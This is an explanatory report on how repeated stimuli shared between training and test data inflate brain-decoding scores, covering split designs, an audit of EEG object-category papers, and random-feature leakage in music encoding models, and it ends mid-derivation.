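# Repeated stimuli in training and test data: how splits that ignore item identity inflate decoding and retrieval scores

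## Items, trials and the ways of splitting data

Item leakage is an error in testing machine-learning models in which different recordings of the same item appear in both the training and test data. The item might be a picture that one volunteer saw many times or a story that many volunteers heard. The model can then score well by recognising that picture or story, while researchers credit it with a more general ability, such as reading the category of any object from brain activity.

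Most of the well-documented cases come from brain decoding, where a model receives a recording of neural activity and predicts what the person saw, heard, read or tried to say. The recordings usually come from electroencephalography (EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp), magnetoencephalography (MEG, which measures the magnetic fields of neural currents) or functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI, which follows changes in blood oxygen). These experiments repeat pictures and stories for good reasons, and the repetition becomes a problem only when researchers split the data for testing.

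### Training data and test data

A model is trained on examples labelled with the right answers, but its score on those examples doesn't show how well it will do on new ones. *Cross-validation*, a page in the user guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the extreme case of a model that just repeats the labels it has seen, which would get a perfect score but predict nothing useful on new data. Researchers therefore make a train-test split, setting some of the data aside before training and scoring the model only on that portion. To compare different settings of the model, they need a third portion, the validation set, because tuning against the test set leaks information about it into the model.

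When researchers split the data only once, the test examples are never used for training, and the score depends on which examples happened to land in the test set. In k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into k parts of about equal size, called folds, then train on all but one and test on the one left out. They repeat this until each fold has been the test set once, and report the average score. With ten folds, each of the ten models trains on about 90 percent of the data.

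Ordinary k-fold cross-validation assumes that examples are independent, which is often false. Several blood samples from one patient resemble each other, for example, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test data. Grouped cross-validation prevents this by giving every example a group label and keeping all examples with the same label in one fold. The researcher has to choose the groups. The software guide's examples are patients and experimental subjects, so a researcher who follows them will group by person, but in most of the cases in this report the relevant group is the picture, sentence or story.

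### Why experiments repeat items

An *item*, or stimulus, is a picture, sentence, story or sound that the researchers present. It counts as one item no matter how many people perceive it or how often. A *participant* is a person whose responses the researchers record. A *trial* is one recording of one participant's response to one presentation of an item. A *session* is one sitting of recording, and a participant may have several. If 10 participants each see 50 pictures 20 times, the dataset has 10,000 trials and 50 items. Recording more responses to the same pictures would add trials but not items.

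The oldest reason for repeating stimuli is to reduce noise, because the response to a single picture is small compared with other brain activity and noise from the equipment. Averaging over many trials removes whatever is inconsistent between them and, if the noise is uncorrelated, recovers the underlying response (Skukies, Schepers and Ehinger, 2025, *Brain responses vary in duration*). *Intraoperative somatosensory evoked potential (SEP) monitoring*, a position statement for clinicians who monitor the nervous system during surgery, reports that the amplitude of the random background falls with the square root of the number of trials. A hundred trials therefore cut it to a tenth. The statement suggests about 300 trials as a starting point.

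Showing a small, well-chosen set of pictures many times is also easier than assembling a large one. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, point out that it is slow and difficult to assemble a large set in which no category happens to be brighter or higher in contrast than another.

Other experiments repeat items across people. Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, describe the logic for stories and films. They write the activity of one spot in participant A's brain over time as

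x_A(t) = α_A c(t) + β_A id_A(t) + ε_A(t),

where c(t) is the part of the response that the story evokes in everybody, id_A(t) is the part it evokes only in A, and ε_A(t) is noise and unrelated thought. Correlate A's recording with B's, and only c(t) can produce a systematic correlation. The method tells researchers which brain regions follow the story without any theory of what those regions compute, and it works only if all participants hear the same story with the same timing. Plenty of the datasets on which people now train decoders have this design.

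### Four splits of one grid

If four participants each perceive four items once, there are 16 trials. In this example, participant 4 and item D are held out for testing.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | both familiar | both familiar | both familiar | new item |
| Participant 2 | both familiar | both familiar | both familiar | new item |
| Participant 3 | both familiar | both familiar | both familiar | new item |
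| Participant 4 | new participant | new participant | new participant | both new |

A random split assigns trials to training or test without regard to row or column. If it draws 1B, 2D, 3A and 4C as test trials, every item and every participant in the test set also occurs in training. A participant-disjoint split tests on the bottom row, an item-disjoint split tests on the right-hand column, and a doubly disjoint split tests only on the bottom right corner.

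| Split | Test trials | Training trials | Are test items in training? | Are test participants in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any 4, e.g. 1B, 2D, 3A, 4C | the other 12 | yes | yes |
| Participant-disjoint | 4A, 4B, 4C, 4D | 12, from participants 1–3 | yes | no |
| Item-disjoint | 1D, 2D, 3D, 4D | 12, with items A–C | no | yes |
| Doubly disjoint | 4D | 9, from participants 1–3 with items A–C | no | no |

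The doubly disjoint split leaves six of the 16 trials out of both training and test. Shubi, Hadar and Berzak (2024), in *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements*, used such trials as additional test sets. Their models predicted from a person's eye movements over a paragraph whether that person was reading for general comprehension or looking for the answer to a question. The data were 19,438 trials from 360 readers with 54 paragraphs each. In each of ten splits, 64 percent of the trials were for training and 17 percent for validation. The rest formed three test sets: new paragraphs read by familiar people (9 percent), familiar paragraphs read by new people (9 percent), and new paragraphs read by new people (1 percent).

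Each of these test sets matches a practical use. Results on new paragraphs matter for an e-learning system that already has data on its users. Results on new people matter for an exam whose text other readers have already worked through. Only the smallest set, in which both the readers and the texts are new, tests predictions for an arbitrary reader with an arbitrary text. *Eyettention II* (2026), which describes a model of where and how long readers look, includes the same doubly disjoint test and compensates for its small size by redrawing the readers and sentences five times.

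Reader identity can leak as well as item identity, so what to hold out depends on what the label is attached to. In the reading data, each participant kept the same goal for all 54 paragraphs, so a model that recognises the reader can infer the goal. One model, which used eye movements without the text, scored 71.5 percent on new paragraphs from familiar readers and 61.0 percent on familiar paragraphs from new readers, where chance was 50 percent. Recognition of individual readers would explain that gap, though the best-performing models showed hardly any gap.

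### Leaving out a participant does not leave out the items

Of the four splits, the participant-disjoint one misleads people most easily, because it looks strict. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) describes leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, in which each participant in turn is the test set, as the standard for claims about new people. For tests within one person, it recommends splitting by block or session, since trials recorded close together share slow drifts in the signal. Both splits are sound for the problems they address, but if every participant saw the same pictures in every session, every test picture also appears in the training set.

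In SEED and FACED, two standard datasets for EEG emotion recognition, participants watched film clips, each of which the designers had assigned one emotion beforehand. FACED has 123 participants and 28 clips. If a split holds out one participant for testing, the same 28 clips still appear in both the training and test data, with the same emotion labels.

Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, examined three published models that researchers had tested only on new participants. They first trained a linear classifier on each model's internal representation of the EEG to identify which clip a person was watching. On people outside its training data, the classifier was correct at six to fifteen times the chance rate. They then retrained the stage of each model that assigns the emotion, leaving out some of the clips, and compared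 its accuracy on new people watching familiar clips with its accuracy on new people watching the omitted clips. Accuracy was lower on the omitted clips in every comparison, by between 2 and 44 percentage points.

When the task was to separate positive from negative clips in FACED, the model DAEST scored 81.8 percent on familiar clips and 61.0 percent on new ones, with chance at 50. Xu and Plataniotis correct this 20.8-point loss to 26.1 points because the same procedure, run with shuffled labels, favoured the new clips by about five points. The correction assumes that the bias is equally large with real labels. The 44-point loss comes from the version with nine emotions. Each test fold there contained clips for only three of the emotions, and those clips were missing from training, so part of the drop may reflect a shortage of training examples for those emotions. However, the earlier training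 stage of every model had covered all the clips, including the new ones, so Xu and Plataniotis regard the losses they report as lower bounds.

### An invented example

Suppose a coin toss assigns each picture in a set to class 1 or class 2. The labels are then arbitrary, so no model can predict the class of a picture outside its training data better than chance. Suppose also that a model trained on brain recordings of people viewing these pictures identifies the picture on 60 percent of trials and guesses the class on the rest.

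Under a random split, every test picture also occurs in training. On the trials where the model recognises the picture it has the right label, and on the others it is right half the time:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

The model scores 80 percent under the leaky split but 50 percent on new pictures, for which it has no memorized labels. This difference of 30 percentage points is the *inflation*, the score under a leaky split minus the same method's score on unseen items.

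The same arithmetic applies to models with some real ability. Let q be the share of trials on which the model recognises the item, and g its accuracy on items it does not recognise. The model scores q + (1 − q)g under a random split and g on new items, so the random split inflates its score by q(1 − g). An 80 percent score under a random split could come from the useless model above (q = 0.6, g = 0.5), an excellent one (q = 0, g = 0.8), or anything in between. An item-disjoint split measures g directly.

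Kilgallen and colleagues ran a very similar experiment on real EEG. They sorted pictures into meaningless "pseudocategories" and tested each trained model on new recordings of its training pictures and on recordings of new pictures. The models scored above chance on the new recordings of training pictures but close to chance on the new pictures.

### Why independent noise does not help

A new recording of a picture is not independent test data if the training set contains other recordings of the same picture, even though no two trials are identical. Neuroscientists have a particular reason to overlook this, because their field has spent years learning to avoid "double-dipping", in which a researcher uses the same noisy measurements to form a conclusion and then to test it. A random split of trials avoids that error, since the noise in the test trials is new. Kim (2026), in *Stimulus-Driven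 Leakage in Naturalistic Neuroimaging*, calls the problem with repeated pictures "inverse double-dipping", because the signal repeats instead of the noise.

Each trial can be written as s + e, where s is the response that the item evokes every time and e is noise that differs from trial to trial. A model that trains on n trials of an item can, in effect, average them, leaving s plus noise that is smaller by a factor of √n. With 64 training trials, the noise shrinks to an eighth. A test trial of the same item has a new e but the same s. Even though the noise is independent, matching s to the stored average is enough to identify the item, and the model has already learned that item's label.

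Repetition makes an experiment more sensitive, but it also gives the model a cleaner template to recognise. The same argument applies when different people hear the same story, with the shared response c(t) replacing s. Kilgallen and colleagues compare this to a computer vision test that makes many noisy copies of a few photographs and puts copies of the same photograph in both the training set and the test set. Hardly anyone would accept that as a test on new images.

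Errors of this sort are a form of data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and sorted it into eight types. Repeated items fall mainly under non-independence between training and test samples, which counts as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence. A separate type covers outright duplicates.

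### Three scores

Studies in which a model chooses among a few classes report accuracy. Three scores are common in studies where the model picks the right item from a list of candidates or writes out text.

*R@1*, or rank-1 retrieval accuracy, is the share of queries for which the model ranks the correct candidate first. A query might be three seconds of MEG, and the candidates all the speech segments in the test set. More generally, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, define R@K as the share of queries for which the correct candidate is among the first K. Chance for R@1 is one divided by the number of candidates, so the same score means different things for lists of different lengths. In the datasets they used, chance is about 0.26 percent with 388 candidates and about 0.07 percent with 1,464. They also removed duplicate segments from the lists, because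 with two copies of the right answer, neither the ranking nor the chance level would be well defined.

*BLEU-1* scores generated text against a reference text by counting shared words. *Early evidence of how LLMs outperform traditional systems on OCR/HTR tasks* (2025), a study of machine transcription of historical records, sets out the formula for the whole BLEU family. For single words it comes to

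BLEU-1 = 100 × BP × (matching words ÷ generated words).

A generated word counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a model cannot raise its score by repeating a common word such as "the". BP penalizes short output. It equals 1 if the generated text is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the generated text.

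*Word error rate* is (S + D + I) ÷ N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted to turn the reference into the generated text, and N is the number of words in the reference. Lower is better, and a long, wrong output can push the rate above 100 percent. In their survey of the field, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue that picking out a candidate, recovering the meaning and transcribing the exact words require different tests, even when all three produce text.

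BLEU-1 ignores word order and can reward a sentence with the wrong meaning, as two made-up outputs show. If the reference is "the boy ran to the house", the output "to the house the boy ran" contains exactly the right words and gets a BLEU-1 of 100, yet it takes six edits to match the six-word reference, a word error rate of 100 percent. The output "the man went to the shop" gets the person, the action and the place wrong, but it shares "the", "to" and "the" with the reference and gets a BLEU-1 of 50. A system that writes common words in a plausible order can earn such points without any information from the brain.

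## Object categories from EEG: 72 pictures shown 72 times each

Kaneshiro, Perreau Guimaraes and colleagues at Stanford University (2015) released EEG recordings of ten people looking at 72 photographs. In *A Representational Similarity Analysis of the Dynamics of Object Processing*, they used a classifier to study which kinds of object evoke similar responses in the brain. If the classifier often mistook animal faces for human bodies, for example, the responses to the two were presumably alike. Its accuracy mattered little for this purpose as long as it beat chance. Other groups later used the recordings as a benchmark for decoding models, where accuracy was the main result, and nearly all of them kept a split that puts every picture in both the training and test sets.

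### The recordings

The photographs fell into six categories of twelve: human bodies, human faces, animal bodies, animal faces, fruit and vegetables, and man-made objects. Each picture appeared for half a second, followed by a blank screen for three quarters of a second. Each block showed every picture twelve times in random order, and each participant completed six blocks, three on one day and three about a week later. This gave 72 trials per picture, or 5,184 per participant. After filtering, each trial consisted of the voltages at 124 electrodes at 32 points in time.

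When an experiment shows all pictures of one category in a single stretch, a model can tell the categories apart by slow drifts in the signal. This experiment showed the pictures in random order, so any inflation has to come from the pictures themselves.

For each participant, Kaneshiro and colleagues shuffled the trials and ran ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, so each fold had about 65 of a picture's 72 trials in the training set and about seven in the test set. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method that separates classes with straight boundaries, classified 40.68 percent of trials correctly, where chance is 16.67 percent.

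They then used the same kind of classifier to identify the exact photograph from all 72, and it was right on 14.46 percent of trials, more than ten times the chance rate of 1.39 percent. Training and test data can legitimately share pictures in that task, since a model can't identify a particular photograph without some record of the response to it. In the six-category task, however, sharing pictures could inflate the score. Half a second of EEG evidently carries enough information to identify the picture fairly often, so a classifier could get the category right by recognizing a picture from training.

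Kaneshiro and colleagues recognized part of the problem, cautioning that they had decoded responses to specific images of faces. They said that decoding a person's identity would require pictures of the same person in different poses and lighting, and that the same reservation applied substantially to the other images and categories.

### Eighteen papers with shared pictures

Kilgallen and colleagues searched for every paper that had used the Stanford recordings to decode object categories. They found 19, including the original, and concluded that 18 had trained and tested on responses to the same pictures. The remaining paper doesn't describe its split, but it compares its accuracy with that of an affected paper. (The abstract of the audit counts 16 affected papers. The detailed review in the main text arrives at 18.)

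Most of the 18 papers used ten-fold cross-validation. Some stratified the folds by category, giving each fold the same number of trials from every class. This is good practice for other reasons, but it doesn't prevent item leakage, because all 72 pictures still occur in every fold. Two papers tested on a single trial per picture and trained on the rest, which gave the models the largest possible number of repetitions to learn from and made the test score very noisy.

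Two of the 18 papers listed by Kilgallen and colleagues, which share a lead author, did note that repetition could bias what a model learns. They cut the data down to twelve trials per picture and checked their findings on other datasets. Kilgallen and colleagues expect the effect on these two papers to be much smaller.

Unlike the original paper, most of the later ones proposed a new deep-learning model and used its accuracy on the Stanford data as the main evidence that it was better. Published accuracy rose from 40.68 percent in 2015 to 54.82 percent for the best model the audit examined.

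### One model and two test sets

One way to measure the inflation is to train one model under a random split and another under an item-disjoint split, then subtract the second score from the first. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2024) did roughly this in *Repeated Exemplar Leakage in EEG Category Decoding*. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of the leak, because the two models have different training data and a neural network gives somewhat different results each time it is trained, even on the same data.

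For the 2025 audit, they therefore devised paired cross-validation, which trains each model once and tests it twice. For one participant, it works as follows.

1. Deal the 72 pictures into twelve groups of six, with one picture from each category in every group.
2. Separately, deal the 72 trials of each picture into twelve parts of six trials.
3. For the first fold, set aside the first group of pictures and also the first part of the trials of every picture.
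4. Train the model on everything that remains, which is 66 trials of each of 66 pictures.
5. Test it on the trials set aside from those 66 pictures. The trials are new but the pictures are known.
6. Test the same model on the six pictures it has never met.
7. Repeat with the next group and the next part until each has served once.

The numbers come out neatly:

| | 66 trials of each picture | The other 6 trials |
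|---|---|---|
| 66 pictures | training: 4,356 trials | test on known pictures: 396 trials |
| The other 6 pictures | test on new pictures: 396 trials | unused: 36 trials |

Both test sets have the same size and balance of categories, they come from the same person in the same sessions, and the same model is tested on both. They differ in whether their pictures appeared in the training data, so the gap between the two scores is a direct estimate of the inflation.

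Holding out one picture from each category at a time is called leave-one-stimulus-per-class-out cross-validation, and Kilgallen and colleagues recommend it for ordinary evaluations as well. Each picture appears in the test set exactly once, the classes stay balanced, and the model trains on eleven of the twelve pictures per category, which matters when there are so few. A larger picture set requires more folds, which may take too much computing time. In that case, grouped cross-validation with the picture as the group, stratified by class, also keeps test pictures out of the training data but puts more pictures in each fold.

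### How much the scores fell

Seven of the papers came with code or enough detail to rebuild their models. Kilgallen and colleagues rebuilt eight models from these papers and added six common methods from the wider EEG literature. The table gives ten of the fourteen. The neural networks include convolutional networks, which scan the signal with small filters; recurrent networks, which process it one step after another; graph networks, which model the connections between electrodes; and transformers, which learn which parts of the signal to relate to one another.

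| Model | Type | Published accuracy | Known pictures | New pictures | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STST | transformer | 54.82 | 45.19 | 40.02 | 5.17 |
| TSCNN | graph network | 54.28 | 45.42 | 39.84 | 5.58 |
| RLSTM | recurrent network | 52.69 | 46.48 | 40.43 | 6.04 |
| EEGCT-Wide | convolutional transformer | 52.33 | 45.59 | 39.76 | 5.82 |
| EEGCT-Slim | convolutional transformer | 51.96 | 50.24 | 42.82 | 7.42 |
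| AW1DCNN | convolutional network | 51.29 | 48.99 | 42.34 | 6.65 |
| ADCNN | convolutional network | 50.37 | 51.26 | 43.32 | 7.94 |
| LDA | linear classifier | 40.68 | 39.82 | 35.36 | 4.46 |
| EEGNet | convolutional network | – | 49.17 | 42.85 | 6.32 |
| kNN | nearest neighbours | – | 25.51 | 24.07 | 1.44 |

All accuracies are percentages averaged over the ten participants, with chance at 16.67, and the inflation is in percentage points. Every one of the fourteen models scored higher on known pictures than on new ones, and each difference was statistically significant. Among the eight rebuilt models the inflation ran from 4.46 to 7.94 points. (The abstract gives 7.42 as the upper end, which leaves out ADCNN.)

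The leak exaggerated a real effect here. ADCNN still scored 43.32 percent on new pictures, far above chance. It beat chance by 34.6 points on known pictures, and lost 7.9 of those points, a little under a quarter, when the pictures were new. LDA lost about a fifth of its margin over chance.

The small inflation of kNN (k-nearest neighbours) is surprising, because this method gives each test trial the label of the most similar training trials and so would be expected to benefit more than any other from repeated pictures. It probably benefits little because it compares one noisy trial with other noisy trials, whereas the other methods can in effect average the 66 training trials of a picture. kNN was also by far the worst at the task.

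An accuracy of 43 percent on new pictures could come partly from visual similarity within categories, so it does not establish that the model decodes the concept of a face or a fruit. Kaneshiro and colleagues pointed out that the twelve human faces in the set share low-level properties, such as silhouette and brightness, so closely that their average still looks like a face. A face held out for testing is therefore quite similar to the faces used in training. An item-disjoint split keeps the same picture from appearing in both training and test data, but it does not remove the similarity between different pictures in a category.

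### Better models gain more from the leak

Kilgallen and colleagues next asked whether the inflation depends on how good a model is. They took one pair of scores for each model and participant and fitted a straight line, allowing for the fact that some models and some participants have generally higher or lower inflation. The result was

inflation = −6.19 + 0.26 × accuracy on known pictures.

A model with 40 percent on known pictures would have an inflation of about 4.2 points, and a model with 50 percent about 6.8. Subtracting the inflation from the leaky accuracy gives the accuracy on new pictures:

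accuracy on new pictures = 6.19 + 0.74 × accuracy on known pictures.

If a new model beats an old one by one point under the leaky split, the expected gain on new pictures is about 0.74 points. The paper prints 0.76 here, which must be a slip, because it also gives 1.35 as the factor by which gains are exaggerated, and 1 ÷ 0.74 is 1.35. The line only describes models in the range studied. It gives zero inflation at about 24 percent accuracy and negative inflation below that, so it makes no sense as a general law.

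Because the inflation is computed from the leaky accuracy, random error in that accuracy would make this regression slope upward even if the two were unrelated. That error can't explain much of the slope here. Each participant's score for a model is based on 4,752 test trials, which puts the random error below one percentage point, while the models' average scores range from 25 to 51 percent.

A plausible cause of the slope is that a model that extracts more from a noisy half second of EEG also extracts more of what is peculiar to one photograph. In the formula from the invented example, the inflation is q(1 − g). A better model has a higher g, which reduces the inflation, but it also recognises pictures more often, and the rise in q outweighs the rise in g. For ADCNN the formula gives a q of 0.14, as if the model recognised about one test picture in seven and took the label from memory.

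In their 2024 study, Kilgallen and colleagues estimated a larger correction. They trained six models separately under each split and estimated that each point above chance under the leaky split corresponded to only 0.66 points on new pictures. From this they inferred that the highest accuracy then published, TSCNN's 54.28 percent, might be inflated by 12.73 points. That figure is 34 percent of the model's lead over chance, so it leaves out the constant term of the fitted line. The 2025 equation includes the constant and gives 7.9 points for the same model, so the later estimate is the better one to use.

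### What happens to the rankings

In the audit, the models rank in nearly the same order on new pictures as on known ones. ADCNN is first and kNN last in both cases, and the models that swap places are within about a point of each other. The gaps are smaller on new pictures, where the best of the seven rebuilt neural networks leads the worst by 3.6 points, compared with 6.1 on known pictures. Accuracies vary by about five points around the mean across the ten participants, so much of the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

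Kilgallen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that all the advances of the later papers over the original study appear to vanish once the leak is removed. Their own table doesn't support this. On new pictures, LDA, the original study's method, scored 35.36 percent, and the seven later models beat it by between 4.4 and 8.0 points. The advances vanish only if one compares the later models' scores on new pictures, 40 to 43 percent, with the original study's 40.68 percent on known pictures, which is inflated by the leak. A fairer conclusion is that deep learning did improve on LDA with these data, and that for ADCNN the gain was about 70 percent as large as the leaky scores suggest.

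The published ranking holds up much less well on new pictures. STST and TSCNN have the highest accuracies in the literature, but come fifth and sixth among the eight rebuilt models. ADCNN moves from seventh place to first. Item leakage can't be the main reason, since the rebuilt STST and TSCNN fell nine to ten points short of their published scores even on known pictures. Either the rebuilt versions lack something the originals had, or the published scores have errors from sources other than shared pictures.

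### Which categories the leak flatters

The inflation also varied by category. Averaged over the models, it was 7.7 points for man-made objects, 6.4 for human bodies, 5.9 for animal bodies, 5.8 for fruit and vegetables and 4.6 for animal faces, but 2.0 for human faces. Human faces were also the easiest category to decode, at 63 percent in the original study. The leaky split generally inflated scores more for harder categories, so the six categories looked more evenly decodable than they are.

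The formula q(1 − g) reconciles this with the finding that the models with the highest scores had the largest inflation. Human faces have a high g, which leaves few errors for recognition to correct, and probably a low q. When Kaneshiro and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the twelve pictures of one category apart, accuracy was 18.3 percent for human faces and 28.9 percent for man-made objects, with chance at 8.3 percent. The brain's responses to different faces are hard to distinguish, so a model is less likely to recognise an individual face picture and look up its label.

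The classifier's mistakes matter more to the original study than its overall accuracy, because the study used them to map the similarities between categories. On pictures seen in training, LDA confused man-made objects with fruit and vegetables less often than it classified them correctly, but on new pictures it confused them almost as often as it got them right. Kilgallen and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the similarity analysis, and the distances between categories do need recomputing. But the corrected scores strengthen one of the study's main conclusions, that the two inanimate categories form a single cluster.

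### Decoding categories that don't exist

The pseudocategory experiment uses categories with no typical members to address another possible explanation for the gap between known and new pictures. With only eleven training pictures per category, the held-out picture may be an unusual example of its kind.

Kilgallen and colleagues sorted the 72 pictures into twelve made-up classes, each with one picture from each of the six real categories. A class might contain a hand, a face, a snake, a monkey's face, a vegetable and a tool. The pictures in a class therefore had nothing in common that a model could learn. The researchers then ran the same paired cross-validation as before. Chance accuracy with twelve classes is 8.3 percent.

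On known pictures, all fourteen models scored above the chance rate of 8.3 percent, thirteen of them significantly. ADCNN scored highest at 19.5 percent, followed by EEGCT-Slim at 16.6 and AW1DCNN at 15.3. On new pictures, the fourteen models scored between 8.2 and 8.8 percent, and none differed significantly from chance.

To show where this could lead, the paper imagines a study of whether people subconsciously sense strangers' star signs. The experimenters show photographs of faces many times each, record EEG, and train a model to predict each person's star sign. If the same faces appear in the training and test data, the model will probably beat chance. The experimenters could publish this as evidence of extrasensory perception and cite the 18 papers as precedent for their method, and a journal that had published one of those papers would have a hard time objecting.

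The pseudocategory experiment proves that the leak exists, but it is a poor guide to the size of the leak with real categories. When the labels are meaningless, a model can reduce its training error only by memorising pictures. With real categories, it can also learn features that the members share, and models will differ in how much capacity they devote to each. By the formula above, the recognition rates for ADCNN agree fairly well, at 14 percent for the real categories and 12 percent for the pseudocategories, but those for LDA are 7 and 2 percent.

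### A second dataset

The audit covers only one small set of pictures. An earlier conference paper, *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2024), tried pseudocategories on two datasets, using a leaky split throughout. One was the Stanford recordings. The other was THINGS-EEG2, released by Gifford and colleagues in 2022, in which ten people saw each of 200 test pictures 80 times. As released, THINGS-EEG2 avoids the error because its training set consists of other pictures. Kilgallen and colleagues ignored that training set and split the trials of the test pictures at random. They arranged 115 of these pictures into five meaningless classes of 23 each, so chance accuracy is 20 percent. The classes were balanced so that each had three animals, six items of food, three tools and so on.

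The table compares these results with those of the 2025 audit for the methods used in all three experiments. All scores are percentages on known pictures.

| Model | Stanford, 2024 | Stanford, 2025 | Gifford, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 8.3 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| kNN | 10.7 | 10.2 | 22.1 |
| ShallowConvNet | 12.8 | 11.8 | 27.8 |
| LDA | 14.2 | 10.9 | 30.3 |
| EEGNet | 14.4 | 14.2 | 30.1 |
| Support vector machine | 14.5 | 14.6 | 30.1 |
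| DeepConvNet | 16.7 | 9.9 | 30.6 |

On the Gifford data, all six methods beat chance, five of them by about eight to eleven points, even though each class had 23 pictures instead of six. The larger picture set did not make memorising impractical, at least up to 115 pictures with 80 trials each. By the same formula as before, DeepConvNet recognised about 13 percent of the pictures in the Gifford data and 9 percent in the Stanford data of the same year.

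In the two Stanford columns, four of the methods gave nearly the same result in both years, but LDA lost more than three points and DeepConvNet fell from the highest score to the lowest, where it no longer differed significantly from chance. The dataset and the type of labels were the same, but the 2025 audit searched for the best settings separately for each participant and fold, and its version of LDA first compressed the data as the original study had done. How much a method gains from repeated pictures evidently depends on the details of its training as well as its architecture. The inflation of 7.94 points for ADCNN therefore applies to one implementation, and another laboratory could get a different number from the same design.

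### How far to trust the numbers

The test on new pictures is weaker than the trial counts suggest. Each fold tests only one picture per category, so a single unusual photograph can greatly change a category's score from one fold to the next. Averaging over the twelve folds helps, but the whole audit uses only 72 photographs, and all ten participants saw the same ones. The significance tests treat participants as the random sample, so they support the claim that another person looking at these pictures would show a similar inflation. Finding out whether another 72 pictures would produce a similar inflation requires testing more picture sets.

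Kilgallen and colleagues say that their rebuilt versions of the eight models may differ from the originals. Source code was available for only two, STST and TSCNN, and it lacked the step that prepares the data for the model. These two fell furthest below their published scores, by 9.6 and 8.9 points. The description of RLSTM was inconsistent, so they had to alter the design to make it run, and they could not be sure about one component of ADCNN. If the original STST is as accurate as published, the fitted line would put its inflation at 8.1 points and its accuracy on new pictures at 46.8 percent, which would make it the best model in the comparison after all.

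A more worrying explanation for the missing points is that many of the affected papers chose their models' settings by looking at the test scores. According to the audit, all but two of the publications behind the rebuilt models did this. The exceptions were RLSTM, whose paper doesn't report how the settings were chosen, and the original study, which chose its settings properly but ran its data compression once on all trials, including the test trials. Tuning on test scores does extra harm when pictures repeat, because the settings that score highest will often be those that help the model memorise the pictures. Years of reuse inflate scores further, since groups are more likely to publish a model that happens to do well on the benchmark.

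The paired procedure avoids tuning on the test set, but its tuning still has item leakage. Kilgallen and colleagues chose the settings by cross-validation within the training data, and every picture occurred in all of the inner folds. This favored settings that work well on known pictures. It is a reasonable imitation of how models in the affected papers would have been tuned, so it suits measuring their inflation. However, the scores on new pictures are probably somewhat lower than these models could reach with settings chosen on an item-disjoint split. A study of how well EEG category decoding can work should keep the pictures apart in the inner folds too.

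None of the criticised groups seems to have published a reply to the audit. Heinrich's master's thesis at the University of Otago, *EEG Visual Object Decoding Under Controlled Protocols* (2026), supports the audit's criticism. Heinrich surveyed the field and found that stimulus repetition, block designs and poorly described splits often distort reported performance. Heinrich then recorded a new dataset to isolate these effects, and found that repetition, block design, session structure and preprocessing can each measurably change the results.

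## Predicting brain responses to music: random features that appear to work

The models in the Stanford case use an EEG recording to predict what kind of picture the person saw. An *encoding model* does the reverse and predicts the recording from a description of the stimulus. Neuroscientists use encoding models to find out which properties of a sound or film a brain region responds to. Seung-Goo Kim, of the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt, showed that when the same music occurs in the training and test data, random numbers can appear to predict activity in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound.

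*Reverse Double-Dipping* (Kim, April 2025) sets out the theory and a large set of simulations. The April 2026 revision has a new title and uses the term "stimulus-driven leakage" for item leakage. No journal seems to have published the paper so far. Kim's website lists it as a preprint, and Kim's (2025) online collection of brain maps, *Stimulus-driven leakage*, links to no journal article.

### Encoding models and the ridge penalty

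An encoding model describes the stimulus by its *features*, numbers that change from moment to moment. A common feature for sound is the envelope, which follows its loudness. The brain reacts with a delay, so the model also contains copies of the envelope shifted by a range of delays, such as every step from zero to half a second. For one electrode, the model is

y = Xb + e.

Here y is the voltage at each of T moments, each column of X is one feature at one delay, b holds one weight per column, and e is the part of y that the features don't explain. Researchers estimate b from the training data, use it to predict the recording in the test data, and report the correlation r between the predicted and actual recordings. If r is reliably above zero, they conclude that this part of the brain carries information about the feature.

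*LITcoder* (2025) describes a software library for building and comparing encoding models. It lists the dataset, brain region, features and sampling rate as choices that go into such a model, and treats a split that minimizes leakage as a critical one.

A model with one feature and 64 delays has 64 weights, enough to fit a lot of noise. Ridge regression limits this by penalizing large weights. It finds the b that minimizes the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, and the solution is

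b̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. With a single column x, this is just

b̂ = xᵀy ÷ (xᵀx + λ),

where xᵀy is the sum of x times y over all moments. If xᵀy is 20 and xᵀx is 100, the weight is 0.2 without a penalty, 0.1 with λ = 100 and about 0.002 with λ = 10,000.

Researchers choose λ by trying many values and keeping the one that gives the best predictions on the validation set. A meaningless feature doesn't help predict the validation data, so any weight on it makes predictions worse on average, and researchers end up choosing a very large λ. The weights then shrink to almost zero, the predictions become nearly constant, and the expected test correlation is zero. This safeguard fails when the validation set contains the same music as the training set.

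### Why random features get a positive score

Kim imagines a "Red Team" that wants to expose a flaw in a laboratory's method. The team receives the brain recordings but no information about the music, and it submits random numbers as features. If its predictions succeed, the analysis is flawed.

In the simplest version, the Red Team uses a single random curve u, and there is one listener each for training, validation and testing. All three hear the same piece.

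1. The recordings are y₁ = s + e₁ (training), y₂ = s + e₂ (validation) and y₃ = s + e₃ (test). The response s to the music is the same each time, and the noise is independent.
2. Features belong to the music, so the same curve u goes with all three recordings.
3. Training gives the weight b̂ = uᵀy₁ ÷ (uᵀu + λ). Two unrelated curves of limited length nearly always resemble each other slightly by accident, so uᵀs is a little above or below zero.
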